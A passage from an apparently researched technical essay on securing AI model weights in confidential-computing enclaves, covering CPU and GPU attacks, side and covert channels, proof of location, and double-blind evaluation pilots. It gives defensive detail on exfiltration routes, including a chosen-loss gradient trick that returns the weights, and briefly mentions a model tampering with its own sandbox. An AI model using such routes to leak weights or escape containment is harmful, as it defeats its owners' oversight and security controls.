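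| BadFuse | SEV-SNP on Milan | Code running on the security processor | Researchers told AMD in April 2026; confirm status with AMD | *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* |
| Mior | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and BIOS | Confirm status with AMD | XCA; Khandelwal |

Researchers have also found software attacks on Intel's TDX, including TDXdown, TDXploit and Heckler, which a host could carry out with a modified hypervisor. The table has several entries for AMD, but this does not prove that TDX is safer, since researchers may have spent more time on AMD's design.

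Another attack, called BadAML, exploits the guest operating system's trust in the host. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs with access to all of the guest's memory. BadAML uses these programs to read and change private data. The Ritual employee's essay reports that the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP. Intel's virtual firmware can include the tables in the CVM's measurements, but according to the essay, Google does not publish signed values to compare the measurements with. An owner should therefore use a guest image that rejects or restricts these programs.

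### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have said

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on the day it was disclosed, 28 October 2025. Intel said that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said the same of SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and added that it plans no mitigations. Both companies repeated this position in response to DDRop.

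A software update could not fully solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current processors. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, because its encryption changed with every write. But it protected at most 512 MB, and a server needs up to 1 TB. Intel and AMD gave up the stronger encryption to protect more memory, and new processors would have to offer both.

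NVIDIA does not appear to have published a security bulletin on the borrowed GPU report. Nertney's white paper claims protection against interposers on the server's memory bus, an attack that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. NVIDIA's GPUs cannot provide this protection, because the CPU encrypts that memory. An owner should therefore disregard this part of NVIDIA's threat model and assume that anyone with physical access and control of the host's software can read the CVM's secrets.

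### Proving where a machine is

Since the hardware cannot withstand these attacks, several projects try to prove that a machine is somewhere an attacker cannot reach. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the CPU's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server. The cloud company issues the TPM's certificate, so a valid TPM report shows that the server belongs to that company. On a server that a customer rents whole, it works as follows:

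1. During start-up, an Intel feature called TXT records hashes of the hypervisor and of a software version of the TPM in the physical TPM.
2. The software TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match approved values.
3. The CVM puts a hash of the matching public key in its own CPU report.
4. The owner checks both reports, the cloud company's certificate and the measurements that the two reports have in common.

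This stops a dishonest operator from running the CVM in their own laboratory while forwarding TPM requests to an honest machine in the cloud. The researchers proved this in a formal model and built a prototype on Google Cloud's TDX servers. The owner can also use the recorded hashes to reject a modified hypervisor, which would block many of the software attacks on TDX.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge hardware signatures, but TEE.fail forged them. An attacker might rent a genuine cloud server, take its TPM report and pair it with a forged CPU report signed with a PCK from a machine at home. To catch this, the owner must also check that the CPU identified in the report belongs to the cloud company. AMD's SEV-SNP also lacks the runtime measurements that DCEA needs. When the cloud company runs the hypervisor too, it controls both the virtual TPM and the certificates, so the owner largely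 has to trust the company. DCEA does not include the GPU either, so the owner still depends on the software in the CVM to report the right GPU.

Intel has a simpler proposal, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a company signs a statement that it controls a particular CPU. Resetting the CPU gives it a new identifier and invalidates old endorsements, which would help after a key theft. But an endorsement doesn't show what hypervisor the company runs. According to the essay, Intel had not yet released the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

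| Scheme | Who vouches for the location | State when the essay appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure's virtual TPM certificates | Microsoft | Available, but the CPU report measures Microsoft's own software layer, not the customer's system |
| Google Cloud's TDX machines | Nobody | Google was reportedly working on a link between reports and its servers |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Any hosting company | Specification published, tools not released |
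| Proof of Cloud alliance, separate from the paper of that name | Human witnesses who verify each CPU | Early operation, with no searchable public register |

All of these schemes assume that the data center's operator will not attack its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain from such an attack. An interposer attack in a large data center would also be hard to hide, according to the essay, because someone must get equipment past guards and biometric checks and attach it to a live server. But a single insider might need only 15 minutes, and a government could order the company to cooperate in secret. One reader objected that the essay's advice still amounts to trusting the big cloud companies. The author replied that physical custody is what those companies provide, but conceded that the advice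 does not solve the problem of government orders.

Proof of location therefore helps a model owner most against impostors and small operators whose premises are unknown, not against the cloud company itself.

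## Side channels

Encryption and firewalls may not stop side channels, because the attacker watches effects such as timing instead of reading the weights directly. Researchers have used side channels on NVIDIA GPUs to identify which model someone was running, estimate the length of its answers and recover an encryption key. None of those experiments recovered a language model's weights.

One reason is the model's size. Its 140 GB are 1.12 trillion bits, which would take about 35 years to leak at 1 kilobit per second and 13 days at 1 megabit per second. The key that decrypts the stored weights is only 256 bits long and would leak in about a quarter of a second at the lower speed. Anyone with that key and a copy of the encrypted file has the model, so slow leaks threaten the key more than the weights themselves.

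Most published speeds are for covert channels, where a program that already has the secret deliberately sends it to an accomplice. It might use a shared cache heavily to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0. A side-channel attacker has no program deliberately sending it the secret and usually learns much less per second.

### Older attacks on traffic between chips

The attacks that recovered the most from a model relied on traffic that GPU-CC now encrypts or moves elsewhere. Hermes (2021) recorded unencrypted PCIe traffic between a CPU and a GPU and rebuilt the whole model from it, including the weights. DeepSniffer (2020) used patterns in memory traffic to infer a model's architecture, but not its weights.

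GPU-CC blocks the Hermes attack because recorded PCIe traffic contains only ciphertext. DeepSniffer is harder to rule out because it needs the amount and timing of the traffic, not its contents. The GPU's memory traffic stays inside the package, where an ordinary interposer cannot reach it, but the host can still measure how much data crosses PCIe and when.

Like TEE.fail, HyperTheft (2024) exploited the CPU's deterministic memory encryption. It extracted weights by observing changes in the ciphertext while a protected neural network ran on the CPU. GPU-CC leaves the CPU's encryption as it is but moves the model's arithmetic to the GPU, so the intermediate results no longer pass through CPU memory. It also encrypts each PCIe message differently. An owner who runs some of a model's layers on the CPU to save GPU memory would lose part of this protection.

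### What the host can still observe

The host operator can record the size and time of each encrypted transfer between the CVM and the GPU. On an H100 in confidential mode, Gu and colleagues could tell large control transfers from small ones by their timing.

**Architecture.** A host that records a model being loaded may be able to work out the size of each matrix. In Llama 2 70B, for example, a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers takes 134 MB at 2 bytes per number, and each of the 80 layers has the same sequence of matrices. The recording could therefore reveal the number and width of the layers, unless the loading software splits or combines the matrices. This would matter to an owner whose architecture is secret, but it would not give the host a working model.

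The CPU and GPU exchange messages for every token the model generates, so an observer who counts the exchanges can estimate how long an answer is. A busy server generates many answers at once, which makes them harder to tell apart.

Transfer timing should reveal almost nothing about the values of the weights, because the time needed to encrypt and send a block depends on its size and hardly at all on the numbers in it.

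Power use can depend on the numbers that a chip multiplies. NVIDIA limits the management controller to "card health" readings, but the operator can install a meter on the server's power supply. A meter that takes 1,000 readings per second, at 10 bits each, collects 10 kilobits per second. Even if every bit described the weights, an attacker would need three and a half years to collect 1.12 trillion bits. Each reading combines the activity of thousands of circuits, so it would contain far less information about the weights.

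### Cache attacks between programs on one GPU

All the compute units of a GPU normally share a large cache called the L2, which holds recently used data. Programs on the same GPU compete for space in it, so one program can detect some of what another is doing. Most cache attacks do this by timing memory reads.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Invalidate+Compare*, showed that an attacker does not need a timer. Their attack uses an instruction that discards data from the cache without saving it to memory:

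1. The attacker writes a new value over an old one. The new value is in the cache, and memory still holds the old one.
2. The victim's program runs. If it needs that part of the cache, the GPU moves the attacker's new value out to memory.
3. The attacker discards the cached copy and reads the value again. The old value means that the victim left that part of the cache alone, and the new value means that the victim used it.

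*Invalidate+Compare* tests its attack on Ampere GPUs, which came before Hopper, and Ada Lovelace GPUs, which came out at about the same time as Hopper. Denying programs precise clocks would not stop the attack.

A cache attack shows which memory a program used, but not what was in it. An ordinary language model reads all its weights in the same order for each token, whatever their values, so the access pattern reveals very little about them. A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token, and the prompt determines which ones, so its access pattern may reveal more about the prompt.

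Encryption software can be much more vulnerable. Some AES implementations look up values in a table at positions that depend on the key, so the pattern of reads reveals the key. *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser* (2024) describes an attack from a web page that recovered a full key in six minutes from an encryption service running AES on a GPU. An AES key has at most 256 bits, so the attack extracted less than one bit per second. At that speed, extracting the 140 GB model would take about 50,000 years.

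This attack should not work on the keys that protect weights in GPU-CC, because the copy engines run AES in dedicated circuits and the CVM's software uses the CPU's AES instructions. But an owner who writes a GPU program to decrypt the weights faster could create the same weakness. To exploit it, the attacker would need to run code on the same GPU, which in CC-On mode requires access to the CVM.

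### Attacks across Multi-Instance GPU partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets several customers share one GPU by dividing it into up to seven instances, each with its own compute units, memory and section of the L2 cache. NVIDIA's documentation describes using MIG to give each CVM part of a GPU, so a leak between instances could also affect confidential computing.

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reported the first such leak. GPUs keep recent address translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). To learn how the TLBs worked, the researchers changed page-table entries in GPU memory and checked whether the GPU used the old or the new translation. They found that all MIG instances on Ampere GPUs shared the last-level TLB, although NVIDIA claimed that MIG divided the whole memory system.

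The team sent data between instances on a commercial cloud by creating competition for that TLB, reaching up to 31 kilobits per second with 99.8% accuracy. The channel still carried more than 25 kilobits per second while the GPU was training neural networks. In a smaller side-channel test, the researchers identified without error which of six machine-learning frameworks another instance was running, but they did not recover the model or its data. NVIDIA says it fixed the TLB leak in Hopper.

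Gu, Levine and colleagues (a different team from the IBM study) found a different leak on Hopper when they tested MIG on an H100 and an H200 in *Behind Bars*. When one instance runs a memory barrier, certain memory reads in the other instances slow down. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. The slowdown averaged about 0.7% when the victim was starting GPU jobs. Every job launch triggers barriers, and a language model launches thousands of jobs, so an attacker in another instance can observe the timing of the model's work.

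The researchers recorded 300 three-second traces for each of 20 language models and trained a classifier on them. The classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.3% (F1 combines missed and false identifications). For GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, they could also determine the exact number of output tokens 97.4% of the time, for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. The attack worked best when the victim handled one request at a time. With several at once, the attacker could see the answer lengths but not match each to its prompt.

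These side-channel attacks did not work on the older A100 and A30 because job launches on those GPUs did not trigger the barriers. A newer GPU therefore does not necessarily leak less.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies the GH200, a module that joins a Hopper GPU to an NVIDIA CPU. The GPU counts how often it reads each 64 KB page of CPU memory, and by default the driver moves a page to GPU memory after 256 reads. The paper reports that all MIG instances share these counters. If one instance reads about 360 to 380 other pages, it pushes out another instance's count, and that instance's page no longer moves when expected.

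Researchers used the counters to build a covert channel that carried about 8,500 bits per second. They built another from delays in the driver, and used those delays to estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The customers in these tests ran in containers that shared one driver. Separate CVMs each have their own driver, which should remove the driver channel between them, but perhaps not the counter channel.

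MIG instances also share the PCIe connection, and *Veiled Pathways* describes a channel through it. *Behind Bars* notes that attacks through PCIe mostly depend on heavy traffic, such as when a model is being trained or does not fit in GPU memory.

Time-sharing a GPU does not prevent side channels either. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each virtual machine the GPU's compute units for a few milliseconds in turn, but traces remain in the TLBs between turns. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) used these traces on an A10 to identify websites another user had visited, with up to 91% accuracy.

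### Leaks between separate GPUs

If each customer has a whole GPU, customers no longer share these caches, TLBs and counters, but the GPUs in a server may still share links and the CPU's memory.

*NVBleed* (2025) used competition for NVLink to send 70.59 kilobits per second between GPUs, with an error rate of 4.78%. The tests used a server with P100 GPUs and a cloud machine with V100s, both GPU models older than the A100. In Protected PCIe mode, one CVM has all the GPUs and switches in the server, so another customer could not use this channel, but code inside the same CVM might.

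Sharing CPU memory is harder to avoid. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker used one GPU to repeatedly read their own buffer in CPU memory and timed each read. The reads slowed down when a victim's GPU wrote to many different pages through the same memory controller. On a server with two processors, the typical read took 336 nanoseconds longer than the usual 845. When the victim used the other processor's memory controller, the difference was 0.3 nanoseconds.

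The attacker could estimate the length of a language model's answers almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99), but only when the program could separate one request from the next. The program did so in six of nine tests on the three larger models. The attacker could sometimes also tell whether a model had refused a request, because some models give much shorter answers when they refuse. This worked in two of three tests on a 14-billion-parameter model but never on Mistral 7B, which usually answered such requests at full length.

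The experiment used models that kept some of their weights in CPU memory and moved data constantly. A 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM, with a common tool for storing intermediate results in CPU memory, gave no usable signal. Transfers through a bounce buffer, which CC-On also uses, gave none either. These results are encouraging, but Song and colleagues do not report a test in CC-On mode, where the buffers may differ in size and use.

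Renting the whole server would keep other customers, but not the host operator, off the memory controller. In one test, a program on the CPU also detected the GPU's memory traffic, and a host operator could run such a program alongside the CVM.

### Electromagnetic emission

Someone near a GPU can also pick up radio signals from its circuits. Gu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Zhan and colleagues received such signals from NVIDIA and AMD graphics cards at a distance and used them to identify the websites a person visited and the timing of their keystrokes. The signals came mainly from the way a GPU changes its clock speed and voltage with its workload, so they revealed how busy the GPU was, not the numbers it was processing.

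This attack is harder in a data center, because many GPUs run close together inside metal cases. An antenna across the room would probably reveal no more than when a server is busy. A probe directly above the chip could pick up finer detail, but the attacker would need access to the opened server. NVIDIA does not specify in its threat model whether such a probe counts as a basic or a sophisticated physical attack.

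### How long each channel would take

The table shows how long the covert channels would take to send the 140 GB model and a 256-bit key. The times do not include sending the extra data needed to correct errors.

| Source | What sender and receiver share | Speed | 140 GB of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A memory controller, from separate GPUs | 20 bit/s | About 1,800 years | 13 seconds |
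| *Behind Bars* | An H100, in separate MIG instances | 1.57 kbit/s | 23 years | 0.16 seconds |
| *PAGE404* | A GH200, in separate MIG instances | 8.5 kbit/s | 4.2 years | 0.03 seconds |
| *TunneLs for Bootlegging* | An Ampere GPU, in separate MIG instances | 31 kbit/s | 1.1 years | 0.008 seconds |
| *NVBleed* | NVLink between older GPUs | 70.59 kbit/s | 184 days | 0.004 seconds |
| *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser* | One GPU, used by a program and a web page | 87 kbit/s | 149 days | 0.003 seconds |

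A sender could shorten these times by compressing the model. At 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, the weights take up 35 GB, which the fastest of these channels could send in 37 days. The compressed model would probably perform slightly worse but would still be useful. So a covert channel could leak a whole model if the sender went unnoticed for weeks, but every one of these channels could leak the key in seconds.

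The sender in a covert channel must already have the secret. To get the decryption key, it must run with enough privilege in the CVM. A program with that much access usually has faster ways to send data out, such as the network, so covert channels matter most when the owner has blocked those. The owner can reduce the risk by deleting the decryption key from the CVM's memory as soon as the model has loaded.

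### The lack of tests in CC-On mode

A non-exhaustive search of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no side-channel attack demonstrated on a GPU in CC-On mode. The closest evidence is from the IBM team, which measured a leak by timing control transfers on the H100 but did not use it to learn about a model. *Behind Bars* could not test MIG together with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not released a driver for that combination.

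*When Agents Handle Secrets* also reports that nobody has systematically studied how language models leak information inside trusted execution environments. The open questions it lists include what the patterns in which a model reads its attention data and stored context could reveal.

Results from ordinary mode may not carry over exactly to confidential mode. Launching a job takes several times as long in confidential mode, and the barrier signal in *Behind Bars* became weaker when launches were further apart. But the host operator can watch encrypted messages in shared memory directly, without inferring launches from tiny delays. Researchers could test this by running the same 20 language models on an H100 in CC-On mode while a program on the host records only the size and time of each transfer. If a classifier could still identify the models, that would show that the encryption leaves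 their architecture exposed.

### Which defenses help

**Disabled counters.** CC-On turns off the GPU's performance counters, which blocks attacks that depend on them, including one in *NVBleed*. Most of the other attacks use timing, and Invalidate+Compare needs neither timing nor counters. *Behind Bars* first found its leak with NVIDIA's profiler, which reads the counters, then built the attack with timing alone because it expected secure systems to disable the profiler. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), a study of attacks between GPUs in older NVIDIA servers, suggests using counters to detect unusual traffic, but an owner cannot do that when the GPU is in CC-On mode.

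**Whole GPUs.** Assigning a whole GPU to one CVM is the most effective of these defenses because it removes nearly everything a neighboring customer could observe. The owner of valuable weights should not share a GPU through MIG until outsiders have tested MIG in confidential mode, even if NVIDIA supports it. If other customers use GPUs in the same server, the provider should put those customers on a different memory controller, which Song and colleagues found almost eliminated their signal.

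**Constant-time code** performs the same steps and reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. It is the standard protection for encryption keys against timing and cache attacks. Wang and Oswald describe a version for GPUs that rearranges the AES tables so the key no longer affects which addresses the program reads. Constant-time code does not stop attacks on the CPU's memory encryption, such as TEE.fail.

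Padding hides the length of an answer by adding meaningless tokens. If answers have up to 256 tokens, the exact length reveals up to 8 bits. Rounding every answer up to a multiple of 32 leaves eight possible lengths, or at most 3 bits, and adds about 16 tokens to a typical answer. The server has to generate the extra tokens at the normal pace, because sending empty data at the end would hide the length only from someone watching the network. Batching many users' requests together gives some of the same protection without extra overhead.

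Adding noise to the GPU's own activity adds more overhead. *Behind Bars* suggests issuing random memory barriers to confuse the attacker, but warns that they could greatly slow the program that issues them. Combining many small jobs into fewer large ones would also weaken the signal, but developers would have to rewrite software that often depends on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

Padding and noise mainly protect users' prompts. The owner can better protect the weights by keeping other customers off the GPU and securing the keys.

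### Should a threat model exclude side channels?

NVIDIA's 2026 guide excludes side channels, and the company has treated several reports accordingly. It decided that the vGPU attack was not a bug, although it told Jin and colleagues that newer GPUs would isolate TLBs better. It told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the findings in *PAGE404* a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. They reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink.

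NVIDIA has good reasons to exclude side channels. Almost any shared component can leak something, so NVIDIA could not keep a promise to stop every side channel. Removing small timing differences can also slow the GPU for every customer, including those who don't need the protection. For weights, the arithmetic supports NVIDIA's view that these leaks are coarse. An owner who has a whole server and handles keys carefully loses little from the exclusion.

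Customers who want to protect prompts have more reason to complain, because a leak of a few bits can reveal that a model refused a request, or which model a company uses. NVIDIA advertises protection from privileged insiders without mentioning such leaks. *Behind Bars* also notes that a diagram in NVIDIA's white paper presents cache side channels as mitigated, though the lists of threats in the text don't go that far. The experiments in *Behind Bars* show that dividing the cache with MIG does not fully justify the diagram's claim, at least outside confidential mode.

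The exclusion is reasonable, but NVIDIA describes it too vaguely for a buyer to act on. "Side channels" covers both a leak that shows when a GPU is busy and an attack that recovers an encryption key in six minutes. NVIDIA could list which components customers share in each configuration, which leaks it has closed, and how fast the remaining ones reveal data. A model owner could then decide whether to pay for a whole server, and a company with sensitive prompts could decide whether it also needs padding.

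## Running untrusted researcher code beside the weights

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists several AI safety research methods that require direct access to a model's weights, such as training a small classifier on the model's activations (probing), changing activations while the model runs (steering) and reading the exact probability of each token. Developers rarely give outsiders a copy of the weights, so one option is to run the researcher's code beside them in the same CVM. GPU-CC then protects both the code and the weights from the host operator, but it does almost nothing to protect the weights from the researcher. Even if the researcher is honest, anyone who steals their password or tampers with a library they use gets the same access.

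### Why GPU-CC does not separate the two

GPU-CC puts its boundary around the CVM and treats everything inside as the owner's. Tools for studying activations usually run in the same program as the model because they have to attach to its layers. In PyTorch, a library that many researchers use, the weights are ordinary variables of that program, so a researcher could write all of them to a file with one standard command, without exploiting any flaw.

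Moving the model to a separate program helps only if the researcher does not have root, the administrator account of the guest operating system. Root can read any program's memory, attach a debugger to the model server or replace the NVIDIA driver. A researcher without root who can run CUDA programs still shares a driver and a GPU with the model, and driver flaws like the one NVIDIA fixed in May 2026 can give a low-privilege account more rights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design for running models in enclaves, also lists the risk that an attacker loads an extra program onto the accelerator and uses it to read protected memory.

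CUDA memory handles let one program open GPU memory that belongs to another. NVIDIA explains in its operations guide that these handles cannot leave the trusted boundary, but this restriction does not protect the weights from the researcher's program, which is already inside that boundary.

A researcher could take the weights out in under three minutes. At 4 GB per second, Nertney's limit for the H100, copying the 140 GB from the two GPUs one after the other takes 35 seconds, and sending it over a 10-gigabit network link takes about two more minutes. The researcher could also hide weights in result files or logs. The host cannot inspect traffic that a program in the CVM has encrypted, so a provider's ordinary tools for spotting stolen files would detect only a 140 GB transfer.

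Attestation does not solve this either. If the owner approves an image that contains a notebook server (a program that runs whatever code a user types), the CPU's report correctly shows a notebook server, whatever the user types later. In a similar example from Trask, Messing and colleagues, an administrator logs in to an enclave remotely over SSH and changes the code after the enclave has sent out its signed hash.

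The same paper later speculates that attestation could catch a model that tampers with its own sandbox, because the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Boot measurements don't change after start-up, so the guest would need software that keeps checking the running system and that the model can't tamper with.

### Separate processes in a locked-down guest

The simplest inner boundary uses separate operating system accounts. The owner runs the model server under one account and the researcher's code under another. The researcher's account has no root privileges, network access or permission to use the GPU. The two programs exchange messages through a local socket, which connects programs only within the machine. The owner also turns off SSH, and disables crash dumps because a dump of the model server would contain pieces of the weights.

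The researcher can do only what the server supports. If the server returns activations, the researcher can train probes on them. A probe on one layer of Llama 2 70B has only 8,192 numbers, so it can train on the CPU. If the server accepts a vector to add at a given layer, the researcher can also steer the model. The researcher needs functions written by the owner to fine-tune the model or to compute gradients, which show how a small change in each number would affect the model's output.

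A researcher who writes their own GPU programs needs access to the NVIDIA driver, so any exploitable flaw in the driver puts the weights at risk. Even without GPU access, the researcher's code shares an operating system kernel with the program that holds the weights, and a single kernel bug can remove the separation between them.

Researchers have tried to build smaller enclaves inside a CVM. *EnclaveX* (2026) cites two such projects, *The Road to Trust* and vSGX. The latter reproduces Intel's SGX on AMD processors. An inner enclave might protect the decryption key and the CPU's copy of the weights even from root. But the weights then go to the GPU, which the guest's kernel driver controls, so the enclave would have to contain the driver as well.

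### A second CVM with a narrow interface

A stronger version gives the researcher a separate CVM. The CPU isolates the two CVMs' memory from each other, so the researcher can have root in theirs, and a kernel bug there exposes only their own data. The model's CVM runs only software that the owner chose and measured.

*Confidential Inference Systems* is a good template for the model's side, although Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic wrote it for ordinary inference and put interpretability research and fine-tuning out of scope. In their design, users send data but no code, and the enclave program is a generic loader that communicates only through one predefined tunnel. The loader contains none of the developer's secrets, so every party can read its source code. They then confirm that the running program matches the source, preferably by each building it and getting an identical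 file.

Activations are small enough for this design. In Llama 2 70B, the activations of one layer take 16 KB per token, and those of all 80 layers take 1.3 MB. A 10-gigabit link could carry all of them for about 950 tokens per second. The interface could also let researchers do more than request fixed layers, by accepting a description of an experiment (read this layer, add that vector, continue) that the owner's software would run. The OpenMined team behind a 2024 pilot planned to use NNsight, an interpretability tool, in roughly this way, partly to keep the architecture hidden.

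Even a narrow interface can leak weights. If a researcher can insert any vector just before one matrix and read the result just after it, they can copy the matrix. A vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one column, so 8,192 such requests return the whole 134 MB. The owner should therefore allow reading and writing only between whole layers. As with recorded NVLink traffic, recovering the weights is then much harder, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

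Gradients have a similar trap. If the researcher chooses the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), they can choose one that has nothing to do with language:

L = ½ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²), so ∂L/∂wᵢ = wᵢ

A researcher who can choose any loss and read its gradient with respect to the weights can copy the weights, because the gradient of half the sum of the squared weights is the weights themselves. The owner can prevent this by allowing only losses from a fixed list, or by returning only gradients with respect to activations. Those gradients are the same size as the activations, and they are enough for many studies of which part of a model caused an answer.

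The code that reads requests can also have bugs, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn could let an attacker run code in the enclave or read its memory. Python's common "pickle" file format is particularly dangerous because opening a pickle file can run commands hidden in it, so the interface should accept plain numbers and text instead.

NVIDIA's rules limit where the researcher's CVM can run. Its release notes for confidential containers require a CVM that uses several GPUs to have all the GPUs on the host. If the model needs more than one GPU, a researcher's CVM on the same server can use only the CPU, and a researcher who needs a GPU must use a second server. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page applies the same rule to CVMs that use one GPU, but the driver's release notes allow several CVMs with one GPU each. An owner whose model fits on one GPU should ask the provider which rule applies.

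### Whether one GPU can serve both CVMs

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) looks like the natural way to give the researcher a slice of the GPU that runs a small model. NVIDIA advertises MIG with confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell on its product page.

Forum reports on sharing a GPU in confidential mode are less encouraging. In the undated NVIDIA forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user reports that MIG had worked on their GPU, but the GPU rejected it as unsupported once confidential mode was on. A reply said the combination "is not currently supported", and the user responded by pointing to the product page. In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noted that NVIDIA's first white paper showed several tenants on one GPU but the newer edition does not. Someone suggested that the hardware might support it but had not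 tried it.

NVIDIA's technical documents agree with the forum reply. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe only modes that assign whole GPUs. For driver 580, NVIDIA lists only single-GPU use on Hopper and Blackwell and Protected PCIe on Hopper. NVIDIA's *Platform Support* page for early-access confidential containers on Hopper rules out vGPU, the time-sharing alternative. An owner should therefore assume that neither Hopper nor Blackwell can be partitioned in confidential mode until NVIDIA names a driver version that allows it. These documents do not cover Rubin.

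Partitioning a GPU into instances would give limited protection. It wouldn't help when a model is spread over several whole GPUs, and the instances would still share the components that leaked information in ordinary mode.

### Agreeing on the code before it runs

The researcher and the developer can agree on exactly what the researcher's code does, instead of restricting what it can reach. The developer reads the code, and it runs on the weights only after both have approved it. Two pilots with AI developers have used this approach.

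OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for joint work on private data, ran the first with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe an H100 on Microsoft Azure, in a CVM protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. It worked like this:

1. Each side published a mock version of its secret, with the same format and invented contents.
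2. The researcher wrote the evaluation against the mocks and submitted it, together with rules for its inputs, outputs and running conditions.
3. Both organisations read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and signed their approval.
4. The real model and data went into the enclave over encrypted connections. The code ran, only the authorised researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down.

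For the "real" secrets, the pilot used GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's tests. The researcher could see the architecture. The pilot therefore tested the procedure between two organisations, not whether the enclave could stop someone trying to steal a valuable model.

The procedure took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, though the computation took only 71 seconds of that. Interpretability researchers often try something, look at the result and change a line. Twenty such changes at 28 minutes each would take more than nine hours of both sides' time. Approved code can in principle do anything, including computing gradients and fine-tuning, but the procedure suits a finished experiment much better than an exploratory one.

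In August 2026 Google published the results of a pilot in which two outside evaluators ran confidential prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary Google model, so both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the pilot mainly as a way to stop test questions from leaking into training. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts from the industry body MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts about harmful content in a local context. The model ran on one H100, in a CVM on Google Cloud with Intel TDX.

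OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. PySyft, OpenMined's software, let code run only with both sides' approval. The attestation report covers PySyft as part of the system image, but the evaluation code arrives later, so a flaw in PySyft could let unapproved code run on a machine that had passed every check. The weights could already be on that machine, because in the procedure Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, both sides upload their secrets before they approve the code. In the 2024 pilot, the transfer happened only after approval, which is safer for the weights.

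The pilot was an easy case for protecting the weights. Google owned both the model and the cloud, so GPU-CC did not have to protect the weights from a hostile host, and the evaluators asked only for answers, not activations or gradients. AVERI took more of a risk with its prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could not inspect the proprietary parts of Google's inference code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders cannot rebuild an identical guest operating system file because the build needs private signing keys.

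Their paper proposes a way to approve code that is partly secret. The code's owner redacts the sensitive lines, and a tool confirms that those lines call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can use the network. This works for prompts, which a developer's hidden code might otherwise send back to the developer. It works less well for weights, because the evaluator receives the result of the computation. The paper gives adding two arrays as an example of a harmless local operation, but adding zero to a weight matrix returns the matrix. The paper says that the evaluator's hidden code should use only functions that leak no intellectual property, but it doesn't explain how to recognise them. A developer should instead let the evaluator's hidden code work only on the model's outputs, with no access to the weights.

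Even a reviewer who can read all of the code may miss a few lines that encode weights in a result, and an approved program may download a library that changes the next day. The approval should cover the exact version of every dependency.

The table compares the pilots and related designs.

| Work | What it ran | Who was kept from what | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI, 2024 | GPT-2 on an H100, five rows of data | The tester from the model's weights, the developer from the test data (public stand-ins for both) | Architecture visible; no valuable secrets |
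| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, June 2025 | Nothing; a reference design | The cloud provider and users from the weights; optionally, the cloud provider and developer from users' data | No researcher code, gradients or fine-tuning |
| Google, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore AISI, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100 | The evaluators from the weights, Google from the prompts and answers | Some of Google's code closed; Google also ran the cloud |

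Other work is at an earlier stage. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype for verifiable safety benchmarks on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, and names the H100 as an option for larger models. Anthropic says it is "researching and building" confidential inference. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that keep the model or the test secret, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. None of these projects has let an outside researcher run their own interpretability code on a proprietary model in an enclave.

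### How much data may leave

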